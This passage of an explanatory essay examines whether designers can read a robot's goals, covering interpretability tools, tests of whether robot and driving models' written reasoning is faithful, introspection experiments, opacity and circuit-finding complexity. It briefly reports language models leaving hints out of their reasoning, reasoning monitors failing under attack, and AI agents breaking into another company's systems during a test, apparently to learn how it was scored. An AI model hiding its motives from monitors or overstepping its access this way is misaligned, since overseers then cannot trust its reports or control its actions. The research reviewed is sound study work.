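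Even a complete vocabulary wouldn't be enough to read a goal, because a list of words doesn't show how they are related. "Reward" and "bias" might appear in a model whose goal is to exploit the biases of reward models, or in one whose goal is to avoid exploiting them. "Soup", "basket" and "floor" could describe a plan to put the soup in the basket or to drop it beside the basket. Natural language autoencoders produce sentences, which can express this difference. This is their main advantage for reading goals, but the sentences can also get the difference wrong.

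### Several explanations of one small network

Suppose a designer could read every layer without mistakes. The designer would still have to explain how the network uses what it represents, and more than one explanation may fit. A function called XOR illustrates this. It has two inputs and gives 1 when exactly one of them is on. A network could compute it in at least two ways:

| Input A | Input B | Output | At least one on | Both on | Only A on | Only B on |
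|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network might check whether at least one of the inputs, A or B, is on and then exclude the case where both are. Or it might check separately for A alone and B alone and accept either. Both methods produce the same outputs, but internally the first groups A alone with B alone, while the second distinguishes them.

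Inspecting a network may not reveal which method it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. The network was small enough for them to check every possible location for an explanation. They tested only two candidate methods and found that the network implemented both perfectly, each in several places.

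The researchers applied a strict test to each proposed method. For each step, they identified the activations that were supposed to represent it, changed them, and checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. Both methods passed every time. When the researchers started from the network's parts instead, they found many sub-networks that could compute XOR on their own, and several valid interpretations of a single sub-network.

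Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. A pragmatic person could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Those who think understanding requires a single explanation would need stricter tests than researchers now use. A third option is to require several kinds of evidence to support the same explanation.

The pragmatic reply works well for XOR, because there are only four possible inputs and every explanation is correct for all of them. It is less reassuring for a robot, which will meet situations that nobody has tried. But a designer with two explanations can look for a situation where their predictions differ and test the robot there, as researchers did by moving the coin.

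This objection applies less directly to natural language autoencoders, which describe what activations contain at one point and don't identify how the network works. It applies when someone infers "the model is trying to get a reward" from "these activations contain the idea of a reward". The inferred claim is about how the model uses the idea, so it needs support from interventions or from behaviour in new situations.

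### What would carry over to a robot?

The Jacobian lens finds word-like directions in models that can act only by producing words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the directions may be word-like because later parts of the network can easily use a format that resembles the output. If so, systems with other outputs may be organised differently. The paper predicts that a language model able to generate images could develop a visual component in its J-space. It also notes that people, who act with their bodies, may represent intended movements and spatial layouts that have no short description in words.

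An engineer could adapt the lens to a robot by replacing words with movements:

$$J_\ell^{\text{robot}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial a_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $a_{t'}$ is the movement at the same moment or later. This would show which movements certain activations tend to cause, such as going left and then closing the gripper. That could help to predict what the arm is about to do, but it wouldn't reveal the goal. In training, "go to the basket" and "go to the place where the basket stands" called for the same movements, so they could look the same through this lens.

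Many robot policies include a part that began as a vision-language model, where researchers could apply the original lens. Researchers have successfully steered a robot's movements through neurons associated with "low", which suggests that words can keep some of their meaning after robot training. The part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that produces movements is harder to read because it has no vocabulary of its own. A practised reach may also be more like continuing a passage in Spanish than naming its language. The network might guide the tin to the right place without representing that place in a form that any word-based tool could read.

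A natural language autoencoder is more flexible, because the reconstruction score doesn't depend on what the network outputs. To build one for a robot, engineers would need a separate language model to write the descriptions, and some initial descriptions of what the robot sees and does. The missing variance could be a bigger problem than in a language model, since OpenVLA failed even with a reconstruction that kept 99.9% of the variance. For example, a description might mention a basket near the edge of the table but omit a five-centimetre difference in position that affects where the soup lands.

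Editing the descriptions might reveal more than reading them. Suppose a verbaliser describes the arm as heading for the basket. An engineer could change "basket" to "bowl", convert both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the robot's own activations. The engineer would have to do this in an early layer and repeat the test with the objects in new positions. The description would have captured something close to a goal if the arm went to the bowl wherever it was, but a location if the arm went to the bowl's usual place.

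The computation required would limit such tests. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each set of activations it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to apply theirs to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A robot produces new activations with every camera frame, so engineers would have to choose a few moments to examine, such as the one just before the arm reaches.

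## Can the robot tell the designer what it is thinking?

Interpreting a robot's activations takes a lot of computation, so a designer might prefer to ask the robot what it is doing. Many robot policies now produce sentences as well as movements. Some language models will also describe their own workings when asked, but a plausible answer can be false.

Suppose the soup arm puts the tin on the floor. It might have written "put the soup in the basket" before it moved, or it might explain afterwards that it had misjudged the distance. If an engineer stopped it halfway, it might say that it was thinking about the basket. Each of these reports needs a different kind of check:

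- A plan written before a movement is true if it helps to produce the movement. If someone changes "basket" to "bowl" in the plan, the arm should go to the bowl.
- An explanation given afterwards is true if it describes the process that led to the movement. To check it, researchers have to trace that process themselves and compare.
- A description of a present state is true if the network is in that state and would have given a different answer otherwise. To check it, researchers can put the network into a known state and see whether the answer changes.

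Researchers call a report faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the behaviour.

### Robots that write before they move

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a policy that writes short notes before it acts. Some notes give the next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball, and others give a movement, such as "left arm moves forward". In one run, a humanoid robot was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The robot's next note was to pick up the bottle with its left hand.

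The robot made more progress on longer tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour, when it wrote notes. The team also says people can use the notes to inspect the robot's plans and predict its next steps.

For the hardest tasks, a separate planning model breaks the job into instructions and sends them to the model that moves the robot. This combination failed 22% of the time. Wrong plans accounted for 9 percentage points, misjudging when a step was finished for 4, and failing to carry out a step for the other 9. In that last group, someone reading the instructions would have seen a sensible plan that the robot didn't follow.

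*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a newer system that keeps the same division between planning and moving. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* adds that the planner can plan what comes next while the robot is still acting. The planner's latest sentence may therefore be about a later movement than the one a person is watching.

The notes make the robot better at its job, but that doesn't make them faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "functional" if it improves performance, and points out that such reasoning may not reflect how the policy chooses its actions. To find out whether the notes reflect the policy's choices, researchers have to alter the text.

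### Changing the plan

Trinh, Azam and colleagues did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) with DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a few sentences before every ten steps of movement. They used LIBERO's "goal" tasks, in which the simulated arm gets its task only from language. A program swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box".

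| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Unaltered | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Swapping names only in the reasoning lowered performance by about 21 points, even though the arm still had the correct instruction. In one run, the altered text had "cream cheese box" in place of "stove", and the arm lifted the cream cheese.

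Correct reasoning also partly made up for a wrong instruction. It raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, with an improvement on all ten tasks, and the reasoning text was the arm's only source for the original goal. But the researchers had predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 percentage points of normal, and it was still 38 points below. Some of that gap may come from the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning, or from the way the researchers inserted the reasoning.

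Written reasoning also affects what other policies do. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which using human feedback to rewrite a policy's reasoning raised its success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Trinh and colleagues also cite a test in which a policy called GraspVLA was given instructions paired with reasoning from other tasks. It did the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never did the one in the instruction.

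*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result with DeepThinkVLA, the same policy Trinh and colleagues used. Karnik's team ran the same 100 simulated episodes several times and changed only the reasoning.

| Reasoning given to the policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected to match the scene | 89% |
| Stated action reversed ("release" for "grasp") | 91% |
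| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

All of these differences could be due to chance, though the test might have missed a real effect of up to about 10 points. The text did influence the arm, because replacing it with gibberish changed the gripper commands in 22% of cases. But reversing the stated action changed them in only 19%, so the influence had little to do with what the text meant.

Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the policy's written reasoning. When the reasoning included a plan to grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way during the next ten steps in 9% of cases, moved the opposite way in 15%, and hardly moved in the remaining 76%. The cases with little movement are weak evidence against the reasoning, because the arm may, for example, still have been on its way to the object it was going to grasp. The opposite movements are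 stronger evidence. When the plan was to release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Trinh and colleagues changed which object the text named, in a scene where only language could identify the task. In earlier runs on LIBERO's other tasks, where the robot could infer more of the task from the scene, the same swap lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points. The written reasoning may help this policy choose an object when the image doesn't make the choice clear, but have little to do with when it opens its gripper. If so, a designer could give some weight to "stove" in the robot's written reasoning and much less to "I am now releasing the bowl".

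More accurate notes don't necessarily mean a better robot either. Karnik and colleagues trained a second network to predict when a piece of reasoning was going wrong and to steer the policy towards better wording. Statements about whether the arm was holding something went from 69% correct to 90%. Task success stayed between 78% and 79%, so a supervisor who judged the robot by its notes would have wrongly concluded that it had become much better at its job.

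A plan can also be correct and influence what the robot does, but be beyond the robot's abilities. *Do What You Say* (2025) attributes most of the task failures it studied to the part of the policy that generates movements, which failed to carry out the written plan.

### Cars that give reasons

Self-driving cars are robots too, and several driving models write a reason before they choose a path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They changed the meaning of each model's reasoning and measured how far the planned path moved. For example, they replaced a reason to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear.

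A model may react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. To allow for this, the team also paraphrased the original reasoning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta = d_{\text{changed meaning}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Each $d$ is the distance between the new path and the original one. If reversing the decision moved the path by 50 centimetres and a paraphrase moved it by 40, only 10 centimetres would count as an effect of meaning. In all four models, this effect was small compared with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

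*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Removing written reasoning from its driving models changed planning scores only slightly, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. Manalu and colleagues note that the study compared models trained in different ways, so it couldn't show whether a given model's path depended on what that model had written.

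Alpamayo 1.5, one of the four models, did better in the tests by Karnik and colleagues. In one scene, it was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but reasoned from the green light for traffic going straight, and planned to accelerate. After the researchers substituted reasoning about the arrow, it planned to slow down, and its closest predicted path was 2.0 metres from the recorded one, down from 8.8. When they used their steering network on 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

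They had chosen those drives because the unaided model strayed far from the recorded route, so some improvement on a second attempt was likely anyway. But a simpler method, which picked the best of four pieces of reasoning, did not change the collision rate on the same drives, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. Across all 888 drives, steering made no clear difference to collisions.

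These results are compatible with the small effects that Manalu and colleagues measured. Blinding a car is a drastic change, and a much smaller shift in its path than blinding causes can be enough to avoid a pedestrian. The reasoning may also matter more in difficult scenes than in ordinary ones, where the road ahead largely determines what to do.

A false reason could also do the most harm in difficult scenes. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. Its reasoning and path both responded properly to the hazard, for matching reasons, in only 4.6% of cases.

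They had trained their own model to do better by rewarding it when a critic network judged that its description of the scene, its reason, its decision and its path all fitted together. In ordinary scenes from Germany, 61% of its answers passed this test, compared with 43% for a model trained only to drive accurately. In the scenes with added hazards, only 7.6% passed. That is about five scenes, compared with three for Alpamayo, and these numbers are too small to show much.

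Even perfect agreement between a robot's words and actions wouldn't prove that the words are faithful. Foutter and colleagues note that a policy could compute its path without using its written reasoning and still write reasons that fit. For example, a red light might cause a car both to brake and to write "I am stopping for the light," without the sentence affecting the brakes. The sentence would be useful until the car braked for a different reason. Training a robot to keep its words and movements consistent makes such a case harder to notice.

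### What language models leave out

Researchers have studied written reasoning for longer in language models than in robots, and call it a chain of thought. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning usually didn't mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

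A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. Trinh and colleagues describe an experiment by Emmons and colleagues (2025) with text problems that a model could solve only by writing out the steps. Inserting a wrong step into the chain of thought changed the final answer to match. Trinh and colleagues also cite a warning from Shiromani and Richter (2026), who found that, assuming an attacker could rewrite the reasoning, systems that monitor it did worst on the inputs where no other defence remained.

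The same principle may apply to robots. DeepThinkVLA did no worse without its reasoning, which therefore can't have been essential to the tasks in its tests, and a designer shouldn't expect the reasoning to reveal how the arm did them. But Gemini Robotics 1.5 made more progress at sorting a pile of clothes, which takes many steps, when it wrote notes. A designer can get a rough idea of how much to rely on a robot's notes by deleting them and seeing what the robot can still do. The designer has to repeat this test as models improve, because a more capable model may need to write less. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, had become harder to monitor.

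Incomplete reasoning can still be valuable evidence. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident using the agents' recorded reasoning and the messages they had sent each other, and published its investigation in August 2026. It judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

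METR was right to say only "seemed", because an agent can leave out a motive just as Claude left out a hint. But someone who saw only the break-in would have had little basis for choosing between these motives. The agents also used the messages to work together, so the messages could affect what other agents did, unlike a commentary that nobody reads.

### How a model says it did a sum

An explanation given after an action comes too late to influence it. The explanation can be accurate only if the model has a record of what it did or another way to work that out.

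In March 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other calculated its last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. If the estimate was between 88 and 97, for instance, the only possible answer was 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This method does give 95, and a pupil who described it would probably be telling the truth. But the model had learned to add separately from learning how people explain addition, and nothing in its training required its explanations to match its method.

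A robot could go wrong in the same way. If it has been trained on a lot of text about people dropping things, it can give a sensible reason for putting a tin on the floor, regardless of what happened in its network. Páez objected to systems designed to produce such explanations, but ordinary training can produce them unintentionally.

Designers can't trace every movement the way the Anthropic researchers traced one sum. An easier check is to show a video of the incident to another model that didn't control the arm. If that model gives the same explanation as the robot, the robot's account may still be true, but an onlooker could have guessed it. If the robot correctly mentions something that the video doesn't show, such as a faulty reading from a joint sensor, that is better evidence that it has access to its own workings.

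### Inserting a concept and asking about it

To test whether a model can report a present state, researchers need to know what state it is in. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, arranged this by creating the state himself. His study, which the company presented in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), used a pattern of activations associated with a concept. He added this pattern to the model's own activations:

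$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations in one layer, $v$ is the pattern for the concept and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to add it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the model is first told that someone may inject "thoughts" into its activations, then answers questions in trials with an injection and in control trials without one. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model is told that half the trials are controls and asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

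In one trial, Lindsey added the pattern for text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and less capable models did much worse. VentureBeat adds that this figure applies to the best layer and injection strength.

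MeteoWeb's *I modelli di intelligenza artificiale avvertono quando qualcosa cambia dentro di loro* (2026), an Italian summary of an article that Quanta Magazine published in November 2026, reports no false alarms in the control trials. This matters because a success rate of 20% would mean little if the model often reported thoughts that weren't there. A model that answered yes at random a fifth of the time would have only about a 1% chance of getting through 20 control trials without a false alarm.

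In the successful trials, the model also reported an injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it must have detected the injection from something other than its own text. The order matters because adding the pattern for "shouting" makes a model more likely to write about shouting. If it had done that first, it could have inferred from its own odd words that somebody had interfered with it, as an onlooker might.

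Some details in a successful report were unreliable. The model described the injected concept as "overly intense" and as standing out unnaturally. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* warns that such details may be embellishments, probably suggested by the prompt, with no basis in the model's internal state.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, both at the University of Texas at Austin, examined noticing and naming separately. MeteoWeb reports that they found a simple explanation for the naming, which is that the injection pushes the model towards words related to the concept, so it may say the right word without observing anything about itself. When it got the concept wrong, its guesses weren't close, such as "apple" when the pattern was for denim.

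Detection is harder to explain away, because models could still detect an injection when they couldn't reliably identify its content. They may have a general ability to detect that something is unusual, like a driver who hears that the engine sounds wrong but can't tell which part is at fault. This would be a real ability, but a designer who wants to know what the robot is thinking also needs the content.

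One argument in a LessWrong discussion of *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* is that a model trained to predict what others write gains nothing from introspecting. A reader replied that this is too simple, since the internet contains many examples of people describing their own thoughts. But a model could learn to imitate those descriptions without learning to introspect, which is a good reason to trust the injection trials more than a model's fluent answers in conversation. Lindsey told Transformer that the ability had emerged without training, so nobody had rewarded the model for passing this test.

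Even a model that detected every injection might be unable to report its own goals. The experiment tests whether the model notices a disturbance from a pattern foreign to the network. A goal acquired in training is part of how the network normally works, so it may not seem unusual to the model. If the soup arm had learned to carry tins to a certain spot on the table, it would have done so on every run since its training ended, and it could sincerely answer no if asked whether it noticed anything strange. A model may also be unable to put much of its processing into words, since the word directions that the Jacobian lens finds make up only a small part of its activations.

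## Could a designer ever know a robot's mind as a parent knows a child's?

A two-year-old who points at a kitchen cupboard and cries may not be able to say what she wants. Her father can't look inside her brain, but he gives her a biscuit and she stops crying. He probably doesn't consider that she might want to get to the left-hand end of the kitchen.

The father does this well because he has so much in common with her. They have the same kind of body, they both get hungry and tired, and she is learning his language and his concepts. Unlike a parent, the designer of the soup arm can copy its weights, run the same scene a thousand times with one change, record every activation and delete parts of the network to see what happens. But she can't assume that the robot has any category that matches "basket".

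The philosopher David Lewis imagined something like her position in 1974. Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means if we knew nothing about his mind but had every physical fact we could use. Lewis didn't think anyone could attempt this, because nobody knows that much about a person's brain. Chalmers points out that it is closer to a practical task for AI, since researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of the algorithm and can find out what the system would do under different conditions. The father has hardly any of Lewis's physical facts, but he doesn't have to start from scratch.

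### Reasoning from similarity

If the father spelled out his reasoning, it might go like this:

1. When I reach for the place where we keep food, I usually want the food.
2. My daughter is like me in whatever makes this true of me.
3. She is reaching for the place where we keep food.
4. So she probably wants the food.

The father can see that premise 3 is true, and he knows premise 1 from his own experience. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is about what produces the behaviour. A wind-up doll with no stomach could also reach for the cupboard. But he has good reasons to accept premise 2 for his daughter, because she has a human body, she hasn't eaten since noon, and he has tested his guesses hundreds of times.

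A parent's similarity to his child also helps him tell her goals from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone can't do this. If his daughter knocks the biscuits onto the floor, he concludes that she is clumsy, because he knows roughly what is difficult for small hands.

The network in a robot like $\pi_{0.5}$ learned from human language before it learned to move. The robot reaches for the basket and may even write "put the soup in the basket", so something like premise 3 is true. Premise 2 is much less certain, because training rewarded the network for producing the words people produce, whatever happened inside it. Claude, for example, explained its own addition as a person would, but it had used a different method.

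Still, premise 2 isn't completely false for such a robot. Activating neurons associated with "low" made a real robot arm move lower, so at least one human concept had kept some of its meaning. Chalmers suggests that language models arguably inherit meanings from the language they use, though he finds it hard to say whether their beliefs and goals are mainly about words or also about the world.

The analogy is weaker for needs than for concepts. A person who puts soup in a basket usually wants to buy it or eat it later, but the arm has no use for soup. A designer might cautiously use her own idea of a basket to guess what the robot counts as one, but her own reasons for moving soup are a poor guide to the robot's.

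The argument is weaker for a system trained only by trial and error. People who saw the CoinRun agent hurry past enemies towards a coin could easily have thought it wanted the coin, because we treat coins as prizes. The evolved robot that approached triangles didn't have senses like ours, since its controller received only the brightness of a few patches.

Such a robot is still subject to the same physics as its designer. If it walks on two legs without falling over, something in its controller or body must respond to its tilt. The designer can work this out from mechanics without comparing the robot to herself, but she cannot learn from it where the robot is trying to walk.

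Two networks that started from the same weights may have more in common with each other than either has with its designer. This may be why one language model picked up another's preference for wolves from numbers that meant nothing to a human reader.

### What it means to be opaque

Whether the designer's difficulty is permanent depends partly on what "opaque" means. Much of the philosophical debate starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements at that time, roughly the ones that matter for what they want to know. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

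Ordinary opacity can be temporary. An engineer may find the soup arm opaque in March and less so in June, after she has run some experiments. Essential opacity would remain however hard she worked. If each of a network's 7 billion weights counts as a relevant element, the network is essentially opaque to any human, because nobody lives long enough to learn them all.

But it isn't clear that every weight is relevant. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys never says exactly which elements are relevant. If we divide a climate simulation into a few large steps, scientists can know something about each of them, so the simulation isn't opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it's doubtful that each one is relevant.

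Even the large steps of a trained network may be unknown. Programmers wrote the large steps of the climate simulation, but a designer has to discover whether the soup arm's network has any. Researchers did find such steps in the small network that learned modular addition. Its steps were quite clear, although trying to understand the network weight by weight was hopeless.

Beisbart prefers to define opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By this definition, a designer can make a robot less opaque without making it transparent.

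The degree also depends on the available tools. Beisbart discusses the proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns how many colours a map needs. The proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko said mathematicians couldn't survey it, because nobody could check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that its authors had surveyed all the configurations with a computer's help. If Teller is right, it's hard to prove that people could never survey a robot's network, because nobody knows what tools they will have. But a tool that describes activations in sentences is itself a trained network, and its users have to decide how far to trust it.

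Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, argue that opacity also depends on a person's purpose, background knowledge and abilities. Some researchers who study human vision find neural networks, the standard example of an opaque system, more transparent than hand-written rules, because the networks show how something built a little like a brain could see. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a simple decision tree just as opaque as a neural network, since neither shows the mechanism. Similarly, a shop manager who only wants to know how often the soup arm drops tins can count the dropped tins, but a designer who wants to know whether the same arm will follow the basket to a new place has a harder problem.

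Facchini and Termine also distinguish between the opacity of the training data, the training procedure and the learned model. The soup arm's designer knows a lot about the data and the procedure. If the arm kept learning in people's homes, the data would become opaque to her too, because it's practically impossible to work out afterwards what influenced a robot in an open environment. Parents are always in this position, since nobody records everything that shapes a child.

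An explanation can also seem impossible to find when it is only too expensive to look for. Crooked Timber sets aside how much opacity comes from physical reality and how much from weighing costs against benefits, but the distinction matters in practice. A company that says it can't know why its robot dropped a tin may mean that nobody could find out, or that finding out would cost more than the answer is worth.

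### Héder's self-modifying machines

Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, is more pessimistic. He uses "opacity" for the barrier between engineers and their creation. Autonomous machines are so complex, change so much through learning and need such large teams that no one person can fully understand one, even though every detail of the software is knowable. Designers therefore must decide in advance how a vehicle will make its decisions, without being certain what situations it will meet or what it will do in them. Héder calls this the "design-time knowledge gap" and thinks many of its causes cannot be removed.

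Learning is only one of these causes. Héder describes a computer made of DNA that plays perfect noughts and crosses through chemical reactions. If the chemicals deteriorate, it may make a wrong move, and nothing in its strategy can detect the fault. He then imagines such a computer steering a vehicle, which could drive into an acidic place and damage the chemistry that steers it. Ordinary computers have milder versions of this problem. They slow down when hot, so a self-driving car might recognise the same scene better on a cool day.

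Héder also imagines two cars that are identical except for their paint. The grey one has more accidents than the yellow one because pedestrians don't see it as easily, and its designers might never have thought of colour as part of the design.

Héder's examples are convincing about prediction, but a parent can know a child's mind without predicting everything that will happen to the child. The father can't tell whether his daughter will slip on a wet floor, but he can still know that she was running to get a biscuit. Grey paint changes what happens to a car without changing what the car is trying to do. The hot computer is a more serious example because it affects what the car perceives. But tired children also misperceive things, and their parents learn to allow for it.

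Héder ends by suggesting that engineers could let people interact with robots and see which ones they feel they can predict, instead of providing ever more details of the design. This sounds rather like how a parent knows a child. He observes that people often feel safe around others without being able to say exactly what makes them reliable.

This feeling may be a poor guide to robots. Our sense of what other people will do draws on what we share with them. Several people who watched the R5 rover were sure it meant to throw something into a bucket. A better test would be to ask people what a robot will do next and count how often they are right, including in situations new to both the person and the robot.

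### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Mathematics gives another reason for pessimism. Many interpretability researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that do a particular job. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves results about how much computation this takes in multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer feeds the next. Transformers contain such networks, so the results are relevant to them too.

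Suppose the soup arm opens its gripper in one particular scene, and the designer wants to know whether 20 or fewer neurons could produce that output by themselves. Adolfi and colleagues call such a group a sufficient circuit. The designer can easily check a proposed group by removing all the other neurons and running the network once. The difficulty is the number of groups, which is $2^n$ for a network with $n$ neurons, or about a billion for 30 neurons and about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300.

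A clever search might skip most of these groups, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. That means a proposed answer is easy to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose answers are easy to check. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

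The problem gets harder if the circuit must match the network for every possible input. A network with only 100 on-off inputs has about $10^{30}$ input combinations, so even checking a proposed circuit may be impractical. This helps explain why a circuit can match the network in every scene researchers try and then fail in a new one.

The search remains difficult even when the network has few layers or the circuit being sought is very small. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximate solution, such as finding a circuit guaranteed to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

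However, some useful questions are easy to answer. A designer can quickly find every neuron that is strongly active in all of her scenes with a basket and in none of her scenes without one, just by recording the activations. She can also efficiently find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. This circuit produces the right output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change that output, though it may contain many unnecessary neurons.

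A simple search shows why this is so much easier. Suppose a network has 1,024 neurons, and its output is right when none are removed and wrong when all are. The designer chooses an order in which to remove them and tries removing the first half. If the output is still right, it must go wrong somewhere in the second half of the order. Otherwise, it must go wrong somewhere in the first half. Each test halves the range, so ten tests lead to one neuron whose removal changes the output.

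Adolfi and colleagues think this is why practical methods sometimes give interesting results. A popular method removes components one at a time, leaving each one out if the behaviour barely changes. This method is unlikely to find the smallest circuit, but it is well suited to finding a quasi-minimal one.

The hardness results also concern the worst case, meaning that no efficient method is likely to work for *every* network, including strange ones that nobody would train. A particular network may be much easier. When the circuit only has to work for one input, researchers can translate the search into a well-studied logic problem called satisfiability, which existing programs often solve well in practice.

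Sometimes the difficulty depends on a quantity that people can keep small. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a chosen group. If the group has 20 neurons, she can test all of the roughly one million combinations, even in a very large network.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which the circuits found by one method changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that the methods used on large language models generally can't discover a circuit for an algorithm that nobody specified in advance, which seriously limits their use in finding goals that nobody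 planned.

None of this puts the designer in a worse position than the father, who has never found a circuit in his daughter's brain. Knowing a mind can't require finding circuits, since people know each other's minds without doing so. He knows that she wants a biscuit and thinks the biscuits are in the cupboard, which is a much coarser description than one of circuits.

### A log of beliefs and goals

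Chalmers wants researchers to be able to describe AI systems in this coarser way. He uses "propositional interpretability" to mean explaining a system in terms of propositional attitudes, the philosophical term for beliefs, desires and similar states. Each is an attitude towards a proposition, such as "the soup is in the basket". The attitude matters as much as the proposition, since "the soup is in the basket" could be the robot's goal or something it believes it has already done.

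He proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which another system would record as many of an AI's propositional attitudes as possible over time. His example is a chess program, but a log for the soup arm might read:

- **Goal:** The soup is in the basket.
- **Judgement (probability 0.8):** If I open the gripper here, the soup will land in the basket.
- **Goal:** I open the gripper.
- **Action:** I open the gripper.

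If the tin then fell on the floor, an accurate log would show that the arm had the right goal but misjudged where the tin would land. Chalmers would also like to record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it.

The project doesn't require AI systems to be conscious. Chalmers allows for "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. For example, it may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. To log the attitudes of a more complicated system, researchers would need several things they don't yet have.

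Designers would have to decide which of a robot's attitudes to include in a log. A system that believes one thing arguably believes infinitely many others, since anyone who believes that the soup is in the tin also believes that it's in the tin or on the moon. Chalmers suggests recording only the active or most important attitudes. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and inactive ones in the weights. A log of active attitudes might therefore leave out a goal that nothing had yet triggered.

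Designers would also need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or desire about a particular thing. According to Chalmers, many theories rely on information, use or both. On an information theory, a state represents baskets if it's active when there is a basket, under the relevant conditions. But the soup arm's basket always stood in the same place during training, so the state might equally represent that place. On a use theory, what a state represents depends on the behaviour it leads to. Roughly, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers notes that use theories often leave several interpretations open, and that nobody has a complete theory of either kind.

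The log might also need information about the robot's surroundings. On the most popular theories, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's environment. If another planet had a different liquid that looked and tasted like water, people there would be thinking about that liquid when they said "water". Chalmers suggests using a description such as "the clear liquid around here" when we don't know the facts about the environment. In the soup arm's log, "the pale thing on the right" might be a safer entry than "the basket".

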